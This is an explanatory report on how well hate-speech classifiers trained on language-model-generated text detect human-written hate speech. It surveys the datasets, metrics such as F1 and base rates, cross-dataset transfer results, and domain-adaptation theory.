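# Do toxicity classifiers trained on machine-generated hate speech work on human hate speech?

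## The classifiers, the datasets and the scores

A toxicity classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as hateful or not hateful, or estimates how likely a label is to apply. Social media companies run classifiers on posts to decide which ones to remove and which ones a human moderator should look at. AI companies run similar programs, called guard models, on what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. To build almost all of these programs, people collect thousands of texts, mark the toxic ones, and train the program until its labels mostly match theirs.

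*Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024) gives several reasons why good examples of abusive posts are hard to collect. Reading abuse all day can harm the people who label it. Posts contain personal information, so researchers often share only lists of post IDs, which become less useful as platforms delete the posts. Existing datasets contain very little hate against old or disabled people. Abuse is also rare. One estimate for Twitter is that at most 3% of posts are abusive, and at that rate a team has to label more than 33,000 random posts to find 1,000 abusive ones.

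Language models can avoid much of this. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight models to write 791,283 short texts about 34 social groups for roughly $120 in fees and 40 hours of graphics-processor time. Researchers call such output generated or synthetic text, and often call human posts with human labels "gold" data. Many research groups now train classifiers on generated hate speech, and the question is how well those classifiers detect hate speech that people write.

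### From language model to classifier

Developers usually start with a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, pretrained to fill in missing words across a huge body of ordinary text. The model turns each input into a long list of numbers that summarises the text, and developers add a small layer that converts this list into a probability for each label. They then fine-tune the model by feeding it labelled texts in batches, comparing its predictions with the correct labels, and adjusting its weights slightly to reduce the error.

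Large general-purpose models can detect hate speech without being trained specifically for it, if someone asks them whether a text is hateful. People still use small classifiers because they are fast. Zhang and colleagues timed a fine-tuned model with 184 million parameters at 520 texts a second, about 96 times the speed of Claude Opus 4.6 in their set-up.

During fine-tuning, a classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of training text, without being given a definition of hate speech. Some of what it learns has little to do with hate. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected tens of thousands of social media posts, and *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in those posts are toxic. A classifier can do well on them by treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity. A surface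 feature that stands in for meaning like this is called a shortcut. Generated text can add other shortcuts because generators repeat patterns, such as a stock opening or a particular word in hateful passages. These patterns are called generation artifacts, and they don't help a classifier detect hate speech in posts written by people.

### Toxic, offensive, hateful

Researchers use "toxic", "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful" for overlapping things, and as Casula notes, none of the words has an agreed definition. Roughly, toxic and offensive language is anything rude or disrespectful, whoever it targets. Hate speech is narrower. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, and takes its protected groups from the characteristics listed in equality law, including race, religion, sex and disability. For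 example, swearing at a referee is offensive, while a claim that followers of some religion have no place in the country is hateful even when it is politely worded.

For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues sampled tweets that contained a term from a list of hate words and had at least three people label each one. Most of a tweet's labelers called it offensive in 76% of cases and hateful in only 5%.

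Hate speech is harder to detect when it is polite. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group, and sorts it into six types: grievance on behalf of a majority, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats. Word lists miss it because it contains no telltale word. Sap and colleagues give the example of a remark that employers should not lower their standards to hire more women. Most listeners hear a claim that women are less qualified, but the sentence never states it, so a classifier has to infer it. Hartvigsen and colleagues add that implicit hate can even sound positive, so a classifier can't rely on a hostile tone either.

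### The human-written datasets

A handful of datasets turn up again and again as training or test material.

| Dataset | Texts | Size | Share with the main label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Tweets containing a listed hate term | 24,802 | 5% hateful |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab posts found by keyword | 20,148 | 29% hateful |
| Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments | 50,070 | 26% hateful in one yes/no version |
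| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from US hate groups and followers | about 19,100 | 31% hateful, mostly implicit |
| Social Bias Frames | Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites | 44,671 | 45% offensive |
| HateCheck | Test sentences by researchers | 3,728 | 69% hateful |
| DynaHate | Entries written to fool a classifier | 41,255 | 54% hateful |

In *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues had three paid workers label each post hateful, offensive or normal, name the group under attack and highlight the words that justified the label. The three workers chose three different labels for 919 posts. Some of the remaining labels are also unreliable. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label. They judged 335 of them problematic,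 including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the disagreements, so this does not estimate the overall error rate, but even a classifier with perfect judgement would be marked wrong on some posts.

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had annotators rate each MHS comment on ten narrow points. A statistical model then merged the ratings into one continuous score rather than a yes/no label, running from support for a group to calls for genocide, and corrected for how severe each annotator tended to be. Anyone who trains a yes/no classifier on MHS has to reduce the annotations to two classes. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) averaged the annotators' answers to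 a separate hate speech question and ended up with 35,242 posts. Zhang and colleagues list 39,565 for the same dataset, so two scores "on MHS" may refer to different posts.

ElSherief and colleagues used a classifier and word lists to remove openly abusive tweets from their collection before labelling, so 4,909 of its hateful tweets are implicit and only 933 are explicit. The main label in Social Bias Frames is broader than hate, because Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether a post could offend anyone. The annotators also wrote out the stereotype that each post implies.

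HateCheck is a set of short test sentences, about nine words long on average, that Röttger and colleagues wrote mostly from templates and sorted into 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful statement. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Classifiers that rely on shortcuts do badly on these eleven tests. For example, two fine-tuned BERT models correctly labelled only 12% to 13% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement.

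DynaHate is also human-written, although its title includes the phrase "dynamically generated". For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write texts that would trick a RoBERTa classifier, retrained the classifier on the results, and repeated this over four rounds. The texts were written for the dataset rather than collected online, and they are harder to classify than ordinary posts by design. Vidgen and colleagues also excluded attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals from their definition of hate. Zhang and colleagues include all three among their 34 target groups, so a classifier that perfectly learned one definition would make errors under the other.

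### Four ways to generate the text

The way researchers generate text matters mainly because it determines where the labels come from. The early method was to fine-tune a generator on human posts and give each new text the label of the posts the generator had learned from. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) used GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to produce large amounts of new hate speech from labelled human examples, then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT detectors on it.

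Larger models need only a few examples in the prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GPT-3 either toxic or benign sentences about a group and collected its continuations. They labeled each output according to its prompt, so a continuation of toxic examples counted as toxic. When people rated one ordinary output for each of 125 prompts, they agreed with the intended label for 95.2% of the benign prompts but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. A mismatch between a text's intended label and the one people would give it is called label drift.

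Zhang and colleagues instead added a short description of an imagined speaker to their prompts so that the outputs would vary more. The labels came from the votes of six models, not from the prompt, and a text needed four votes to be labeled hateful. On a sample of 400 texts, the models' label matched the majority label of three human annotators 87% of the time. Two of the six models were existing moderation tools, OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3, so a classifier trained on these labels partly learns to imitate filters already in use.

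The remaining method has a model rewrite human posts. Casula and colleagues had three open-weight models paraphrase the posts in MHS, and each paraphrase kept the label of its original. If a paraphrase tones down the hostility of a hateful post, it still keeps the hateful label, which is another case of label drift.

To remove mislabelled texts, researchers often run a classifier trained on human posts over the generated texts and discard those where its label differs from the intended one. This costs little, but it also discards hateful texts that the classifier fails to recognise, which may be the most useful. Human labels are more trustworthy but cost much more. Hartvigsen and colleagues paid people to label a test set of 792 statements, with three raters for each, and about 10,000 texts for a larger comparison of their generation methods, but they still used the prompt labels to train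 their classifiers on ToxiGen.

### Training text and test text

Both the training text and the test text can be human or generated, and each pairing measures something different.

| Training text | Test text | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | The classifier has learned how people labelled posts |
| Human | Generated | Existing classifiers recognise machine-written hate |
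| Generated | Generated | The classifier has learned the generator's version of hate, artifacts included |
| Generated | Human | What the classifier learned from a generator carries over to posts by people |

This report asks about classifiers trained on generated text and tested on human-written text. Published averages can also include generated test text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, average over three human-written test sets and one generated set, HateBenchSet. A classifier described as "trained on generated text" can also have been trained on human data first. Hartvigsen and colleagues took two existing toxicity classifiers and trained them further on ToxiGen. Other researchers use augmentation, adding generated or rewritten text to a human-written training set.

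Scores also depend on where the human test posts come from. In a same-source test, researchers hold back part of the dataset they trained on. Röttger and colleagues warn that these scores can mislead, because the held-back posts share the quirks of the training posts and a simple shortcut works on both. A cross-dataset test uses posts that other people collected or labelled. For a classifier trained only on generated text, any test on human posts is a cross-dataset test.

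### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Researchers can compute F1 for each class, and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The best model of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90 but an F1 of only about 0.51 on the hateful tweets, where its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61.

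F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of texts in the collection that are hateful. For example, a detector might catch 85% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 15% of harmless ones. If 4,600 of 10,000 posts are hateful, it flags 3,910 hateful posts and 810 harmless ones, so most flags are right. If only 100 are hateful, it flags 85 hateful posts and 1,485 harmless ones, so about 19 in 20 flags are wrong.

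| Base rate | Precision | F1 (hateful class) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 26% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The detector is the same in every row, so F1 may drop from one dataset to another because the mix of posts differs, even if the classifier tells them apart equally well. Ordinary data cleaning can also change F1 by changing the mix. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, remove the merely offensive posts before testing. In the Davidson data, this raises the share of hateful tweets from 5% to nearly a quarter, which would double this detector's F1 from 0.36 to about 0.72. It also removes the tweets that are easiest to mistake for hate.

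When most of a dataset is hateful, even a useless classifier can get a high F1 for the hateful class. A program that labels everything hateful has perfect recall, and its precision equals the base rate. On HateCheck, where 69% of the cases are hateful, its F1 for the hateful class is 0.82. Its macro-F1 is 0.41 because it gets every harmless case wrong.

AUC does not depend on the base rate. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But AUC doesn't measure how well a particular cut-off works. A moderator has to pick a score above which a post counts as hateful, and the cut-off that worked on the training data can flag far too many posts on a new platform, or almost none, even when the classifier ranks them well.

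## How far classifiers carry over between human-written datasets

Classifiers trained on human-written hate speech usually do much worse on posts that a different team collected. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts the most common drop in macro-F1 across published studies at 20 to 40 points on a 100-point scale. People wrote both the training and test posts in these studies. A classifier trained on generated text may therefore be doing no worse than one trained on human text, even if it loses 30 points on human posts.

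### Four Twitter datasets tested against each other

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained BERT on four sets of tweets: Davidson, Waseem (labelled racist, sexist or neither), Founta (almost 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal) and OLID (14,100 tweets labelled offensive or not). Because the labels don't match, they merged them into two classes, abusive and harmless, and counted merely offensive tweets as abusive. They trained one classifier per dataset, using 80% of its tweets, and tested each classifier on the remaining 20% of all four datasets. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

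| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

The four classifiers average 88 on test data from their own dataset and 70 on the other three datasets. The Waseem classifier transfers worst, probably in part because it was trained on almost no racist tweets. Only 17 of the dataset's 1,972 racist tweets were still online when Swamy and colleagues downloaded it.

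A classifier's score can drop on another dataset simply because that test set is harder. The Founta classifier scores 93.4 on its own test tweets and 74.5 on OLID, a fall of 19 points. But a classifier trained on OLID reaches just 77.4 there, so only about 3 of the 19 points come from training on a different dataset. The classifiers do fail to transfer to the Waseem tweets, where the three trained on other datasets score 18 to 27 points below the one trained on Waseem.

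### Keywords and topics

Abusive posts are rare, so people who build datasets usually search for words or topics that tend to come with abuse. These searches affect what a classifier learns. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed this in *Detection of Abusive Language* with FastText, a small, fast text classifier. It reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 on the Waseem dataset, which was suspiciously high because fewer than half of the abusive tweets in that dataset contain an openly abusive word.

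Many of the Waseem tweets are about women as football commentators, and many of those are sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset. Wiegand and colleagues ran the trained classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. When they deleted 25 such topic words from the dataset, about 0.2% of its vocabulary, the score fell to 74.7.

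They then trained FastText on six datasets and tested each classifier on the other five. Three of the datasets started from a nearly random sample: Founta, a large set of Wikipedia comments and a small mixed collection. Classifiers trained on one of these scored 70 to 86 on the other two. Every pairing with a topic-driven dataset scored between 49 and 69. The near-random datasets also contain more openly abusive posts, which are easier to detect in any dataset, so the collection method may not explain the whole gap.

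The share of abusive posts in a dataset explains less about how well classifiers trained on it transfer than researchers first thought. Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with more abuse transfer better, because a classifier trained on the Davidson dataset, where 77% of the tweets counted as abusive, did well on the others. Wiegand and colleagues found that two of the datasets with the least abuse transferred best, but a third with a similarly low share transferred badly.

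### A few prolific authors

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-ran two systems whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 on the Waseem dataset, and found mistakes in how the developers had tested them. One system learned its numerical representations of words from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The second system's developers duplicated tweets from the rarer classes before setting test tweets aside, so the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. With the mistakes corrected, both scores fell from over 90 to below 80, and on other datasets they fell below 50.

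Two users wrote 65% of the tweets labelled hateful in the Waseem dataset, and one user wrote more than 90% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on this dataset by learning how those users write. When Arango and colleagues tested the same systems on tweets from the same dataset by users absent from the training data, macro-F1 dropped below 44. Transfer to other datasets improved when they added tweets from the Davidson dataset and limited the number of tweets per user.

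Generated training data can have the same weakness, since a dataset written by one language model effectively has one author. This is partly why Zhang and colleagues used eight models.

### Different definitions of hate

Annotators for different datasets follow different rules. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of this research, compares the instructions for several Twitter datasets. In the Waseem dataset, using a sexist or racist slur is enough to make a tweet hateful. Annotators for the Davidson dataset were told to consider context and that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. HatEval, a 2019 dataset, covers only hate against women and immigrants, so a tweet attacking a religious group is hateful under the Founta dataset's rules but not under HatEval's.

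More training data can't fix differences between datasets' labeling rules. A tweet in which friends jokingly use a slur with each other can count as hateful under Waseem's rules but not under Davidson's. Annotators can also misapply their own rules. Swamy and colleagues cite a count of 2,161 Davidson tweets in African American English that annotators marked offensive or hateful because of one word, which the writers were using informally to show they belonged to the group.

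Classifiers trained on broad categories transfer better than those trained on narrow ones, according to Yin and Zubiaga's account of *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models* (Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner, 2021). The study compared BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, FastText and an older type of classifier. Training on labels such as "toxic", "offensive" or "abusive" carried over best. Training on "hate speech" carried over less well, probably because people disagree more about what counts as hate. BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer better than the other two. Fortuna and colleagues also trained a model to predict how well a classifier would transfer, and one of its most useful inputs was the number of unfamiliar words in the new dataset. They could not confirm that the share of abusive posts affects transfer.

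By these findings, the Swamy table probably understates the problem for hate speech, because it measures transfer for abuse in general.

### Missing groups and new targets

Zhang and colleagues found that the three most frequently attacked groups in HateXplain account for 44.4% of its labelled posts and the ten least frequent for only 2.7%. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, measured how this imbalance affects classifiers. They trained five models to name the type of group a tweet attacked, using only the Twitter posts in HateXplain. Only 21 of the training posts attacked disabled people, and none of the five models recognised any such tweets in the test data. After training on tweets from 13 datasets, which included far more examples of these attacks, the same models scored an F1 of 72 to 76 on that category.

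One of the 13 datasets covers prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained classifiers on one other dataset each and tested them on this one. The best macro-F1 they report is 19.8, while flagging every tweet as hateful would score 49 because almost all of the test tweets are hateful. The classifiers missed most of the hate because their training tweets barely covered the group it targeted or the events it referred to.

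Hate speech also changes after researchers collect it. Zhang and colleagues tested existing detectors on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark of six topics that emerged after most datasets were built. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a classifier trained on 13 Twitter datasets, had an F1 of 76.7 on anti-Asian hate but only 41 to 43 on hate related to masks, the US Capitol riot and age. Part of that gap may come from how hate speech is defined. Many of the older rules don't count attacks on people who wear masks as hate speech, because they are not a protected group.

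### Current detectors on three human-written datasets

Detectors still have this problem. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared them on HateXplain, Davidson and MHS after removing the posts labelled offensive, and the table gives the F1 scores. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's guard model, LFTW-RoBERTa is the classifier trained on DynaHate, and Detoxify is trained on a public collection of toxic comments. The bottom five rows are general-purpose language models that received only a prompt.

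| Model | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 55.5 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 |
| Detoxify | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4 | 82.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 |

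Each dataset has a different best performer among the four dedicated detectors. Llama Guard 3 is best on HateXplain but worst on MHS, where it scores 16 points below Detoxify. The base rate can't explain its weak result on MHS. About a quarter of the posts are hateful in both the filtered Davidson dataset and the yes/no version of MHS that Casula and colleagues used, yet Llama Guard 3 scores 20 points lower on MHS than on Davidson.

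Cardiff-RoBERTa's 90.8 on Davidson is not a cross-dataset score, because Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained the classifier on 13 datasets that include Davidson, HateXplain and the Twitter part of MHS. They put 4,360 Davidson tweets on the training side of their split, and Zhang and colleagues tested on 5,593, so up to 78% of the test tweets may have been training tweets. Calculated the same way, the overlap could be up to 46% for HateXplain and 15% for MHS. Cardiff-RoBERTa probably did more than memorise individual tweets, because the same type of model scored a macro-F1 of 89.4 on Davidson tweets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados had held back. But it had learned how Davidson's annotators label tweets, an advantage that a classifier trained only on generated text doesn't have.

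Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, show how large that advantage can be. They trained BERT on different combinations of sixteen hate speech datasets in four languages. BERT had a macro-F1 of 91.4 on Davidson when trained on all sixteen datasets, including Davidson, and 49.4 when trained on a subset of seven. A gap that wide implies that Davidson was not among the seven. The paper counts offensive tweets as hateful, which makes 83% of the Davidson test tweets positive. A program that flagged every tweet would score about 45, so training on the seven datasets barely helped BERT on Davidson.

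### Instruction-tuned models

The general-purpose models in the table are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow written requests. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash average about 78 on the three human-written datasets. Cardiff-RoBERTa averages 77, helped by overlapping training data, and Llama Guard 3 and Detoxify each average about 70. Small models do far worse. Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored below 6 on all three.

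The large models still vary a lot from one dataset to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score in the table on HateXplain and the worst on MHS, 40 points lower. Nobody fine-tuned it on any of these datasets, so the gap can't come from the keywords or writers in a training set. It more likely comes from the test sets and from differences between the model's standard for hate and the annotators'. Prompted models can also do poorly on new topics. On New-Wave Hate, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 85.5 for anti-Asian hate but 39.0 for hate related to masks.

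Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, measured more directly what a model loses by not training on a dataset. They compared GPT-5 mini, which they only prompted, with a separate model for each dataset, trained on that dataset's posts. On the five datasets whose main task has a yes/no answer, such as whether a post is sexist, GPT-5 mini scored an average of 2.4 points lower. It scored between 1 and 12 points lower on four of them and 11 points higher on HatEval. Swamy and colleagues' BERT classifiers lost an average of 18 points when they moved to another dataset, but the two studies used different datasets, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

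GPT-5 mini did much worse on HateXplain when it had to sort posts into hateful, offensive and normal, scoring 40.8 against 69.1 for the model trained on HateXplain. A prompted model can recognise hostility, but it hasn't learned where a particular group of annotators drew the line between offensive and hateful.

Fine-tuning a language model on many human datasets helps mostly on those same datasets. Edman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 36 datasets. It averaged 70.3 across 17 tasks, compared with 68.0 for models trained on one dataset at a time, but all 17 tasks came from datasets it had trained on. They also report gains on unfamiliar domains. Dang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on their seven human-labelled datasets. Its F1 rose from 50.2 to 60.2 on those seven and from 43.0 to 48.2 on the nine it had not trained on.

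Dang and colleagues also used a large model, Qwen2.5-14B, to improve a small one, BERT. They added about 46,000 texts from web forums and similar pages, labelled by Qwen, to BERT's seven training datasets. BERT's macro-F1 rose from 49.4 to 78.4 on Davidson, but its average on the German datasets fell by 3.5 points. Only the labels were machine-generated, so this result is weak evidence about training on generated hate speech.

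### What a fair test needs

If a BERT classifier trained on generated text had a macro-F1 of 65 on the Waseem tweets, it would be about as good as the classifiers trained on Founta, OLID and Davidson, which scored 60.5, 62.7 and 69.3 there. It would still be far below the 87.6 of a classifier trained on other Waseem tweets. To find out whether generated text is worse training data than human text, researchers need to train the same model on human posts from a dataset other than the test dataset, then test both classifiers on the same posts, with labels converted in the same way.

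Comparing against one classifier trained on human-written data isn't enough, because scores depend heavily on which dataset it was trained on. On the Founta tweets, the classifier trained on Waseem scored 58.2 and the one trained on OLID scored 91.6. Almost any classifier trained on generated data would look good next to the first and bad next to the second. Researchers also need to check what the comparison classifier was trained on. Cardiff-RoBERTa, for example, would be an unfair comparison on Davidson because of its training data.

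A fair comparison of generated and human-written training data also needs training sets of similar size and variety. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained the same model on about 5,300 tweets drawn from all their datasets and on the same number from MHS alone. Average macro-F1 was 68.6 with the mixed sample and 58.3 with the MHS sample, partly because the mixed sample included tweets from the datasets used for testing. Zhang and colleagues' balanced training set has 67,452 generated texts about 34 groups. If a model trained on it beat one trained on a few thousand tweets from one human dataset, the reason could be the generated set's size or range of targets rather than who wrote the text.

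## What learning theory says about training on generated text

When a classifier moves from one human dataset to another, the posts change and the annotators' rules often change too. Theorists treat these two changes separately. In covariate shift, the texts differ between training and use, but any given text has the same correct label in both places. In concept shift, the same text can have a different correct label.

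Covariate shift occurs when a generator writes tidy full sentences but people post misspelled fragments. When one team's rules count a post as hateful and another team's don't, the difference is concept shift. Label drift is also concept shift, because human readers would reject the generated text's label.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a classifier trained on one collection of texts can do on another. Error here means the share of texts that the classifier labels wrongly. Applied to generated training text, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, their result is:

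error on human posts ≤ error on generated text + ½d + λ

The term d measures how much generated text and human posts differ for classifiers of the type being trained. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of the generated text and some fraction of the human posts. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the lowest sum of the error on generated text and the error on human posts that any single classifier of that type can reach.

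The proof compares the trained classifier, h, with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On human posts, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on human posts than on generated text, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the formula. For example, with 5% error on generated text, ½d = 0.20 and λ = 0.06, the error on human posts is at most 31%, though it could be far lower.

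Conflicting definitions of hate speech raise λ. Suppose the generated and human collections contained exactly the same texts but had opposite labels on 10% of them. Any classifier would mislabel each of those texts in one collection or the other, so λ would be at least 0.10. Calculating λ requires labelled human posts.

Researchers can estimate ½d without labels by training a classifier to tell generated text from human text. If it separates them perfectly, ½d is 1 and the formula allows any error. Ordinary machine-written text comes close to this. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), simple classifiers distinguished it from human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles with an average AUC near 0.97, using only how predictable and how varied the wording was. That AUC typically means misclassifying about 9% of each kind of text, which puts ½d at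 roughly 0.8. The formula then guarantees almost nothing, but a toxicity classifier could still work, because the differences between the texts may have nothing to do with hate.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a mixture, with a weight α on errors in the target data (here, human posts) and 1 − α on errors in the source data (generated posts). The weighted error differs from the error on human posts by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the mismatch matters less as human posts get more weight. But putting all the weight on a small human set has a drawback, because a few hundred posts give only a rough estimate of the error on the rest. In their experiments on classifying sentiment, an intermediate weight worked better than training on either set alone.

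### Why a shared labelling rule isn't enough

Accurate labels don't guarantee that a classifier trained on generated text will work on human text. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample using evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training data, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the test data, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so the two sets technically share a labelling rule, and the points can be arbitrarily close together. A learner that picks the best single cut-off on the training data labels nearly every test point wrongly.

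Text has the same problem, because almost no post appears word for word in both a generated and a human dataset. Some single rule can then fit the labels in both datasets, whatever those labels are, so assuming a shared rule guarantees very little about whether a classifier trained on one will work on the other.

### Covered and uncovered text

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, assume that real and generated data share a labelling rule. Under that assumption, the other conditions for training on generated data to work depend on whether the generator can produce everything that occurs in the real data.

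A classifier trained on generated text can work on real text if no kind of example is too much rarer in the generated data than in the real data. The density ratio measures how many times more common an example is among real data than among generated data. If this ratio never exceeds some fixed number, the error on real data falls at the same rate as in ordinary training. Provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true rule, the error above the best achievable level is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples, so halving that excess takes 16 times as much data.

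A high density ratio weakens the guarantee. If coded insults made up 10% of human hate speech but only 1% of generated hate speech, the ratio would be 10 and the bound on excess error would grow by √10, or about 3.2 times. Making up for that would take 100 times as many generated texts. This is a worst-case calculation, and real classifiers may need far fewer.

A language model gives every possible sentence some chance, but a chance of one in a billion is useless for training, and common generation settings remove unlikely words altogether. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that these settings made it impossible to generate 8% to 18% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that human writers had chosen. If 8% of tokens were unreachable independently of each other, a generator could reproduce only about 19% of 20-token posts exactly. Exclusions may cluster, though, so the figure could be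 quite different. Exact wording also matters less than whether the generator produces each kind of hate at all, and the plots in *HateBench* (2025) show only partial overlap between human and generated samples.

If the generator misses part of the real data, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated data and almost always wrong on the missing part. Odunlami and colleagues prove this by constructing a classifier that gives the best possible label to everything the generator covers and the opposite label to everything else. Testing on generated data cannot distinguish this classifier from a good one, however many examples the developers collect, because none of them come from the uncovered part. If the generator covers none of the real data, the classifier can be wrong about nearly all of it, even when every real example is very close to a generated one.

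The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a classifier. How an ordinary classifier labels posts that the training data doesn't cover depends on its design, starting weights and training procedure.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator covers the kinds of expression found in 80% of the hateful posts people write. A classifier trained on its output misses 5% of the covered posts and 60% of the rest. Its error on all hateful human posts is:

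0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 4% + 12% = 16%

A generated test set contains only the covered kinds of hate, so the measured error would be 5%. Out of 1,000 hateful posts, the developers would expect to miss 50 but would actually miss 160, 120 of them from the uncovered fifth. Without human posts, they couldn't estimate the 60% error rate on the uncovered kinds. Even if they somehow knew that coverage was 80%, they could conclude only that the real error was between 4% and 24%.

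| Case | Coverage | Error on generated test | Error on uncovered posts | Error on all hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 5% | 60% | 16.0% |
| Better on covered posts | 80% | 1% | 60% | 12.8% |
| Wider coverage | 95% | 5% | 60% | 7.8% |
| After strict filtering | 70% | 3% | 60% | 20.1% |

Raising coverage to 95% reduces the error on human text much more than cutting the generated-test error from 5% to 1%, even though it doesn't change the generated-test score. In the last row, the developers filtered with a classifier and removed unusual texts along with mislabelled ones, so the generated-test error falls while the error on human text rises. The calculation assumes that the covered kinds of hate occur in the same proportions in generated and human text. If the generator mostly writes the kinds that are easy to classify, the 5% underestimates the error on covered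 kinds in human text.

A fairly small human test set would be enough to show the problem. Out of 200 hateful human posts, a classifier with a 5% error rate would miss about 10, and one with a 16% error rate would miss about 32. But abuse is rare, so a team would have to label thousands of random posts to find 200 hateful ones.

### What smoothness adds

The constructed classifier works by switching abruptly between right and wrong answers. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by ruling out such switches. They assume that neither the classifier's score nor the true label's log-odds can change faster than a fixed rate between nearby examples.

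Each correctly labelled generated example then has a safe zone around it where the classifier is also correct. Suppose a classifier gives a text a score of 3, where 0 is the dividing line, and scores change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The classifier's label can't change within 1.5 units. If the true log-odds are 2 and change by at most 4 per unit, the correct label can't change within 0.5 units. The safe zone's radius is the smaller of the two distances, 0.5. The classifier's error on real data therefore exceeds the best achievable error by at most the share of real examples that fall outside every safe zone.

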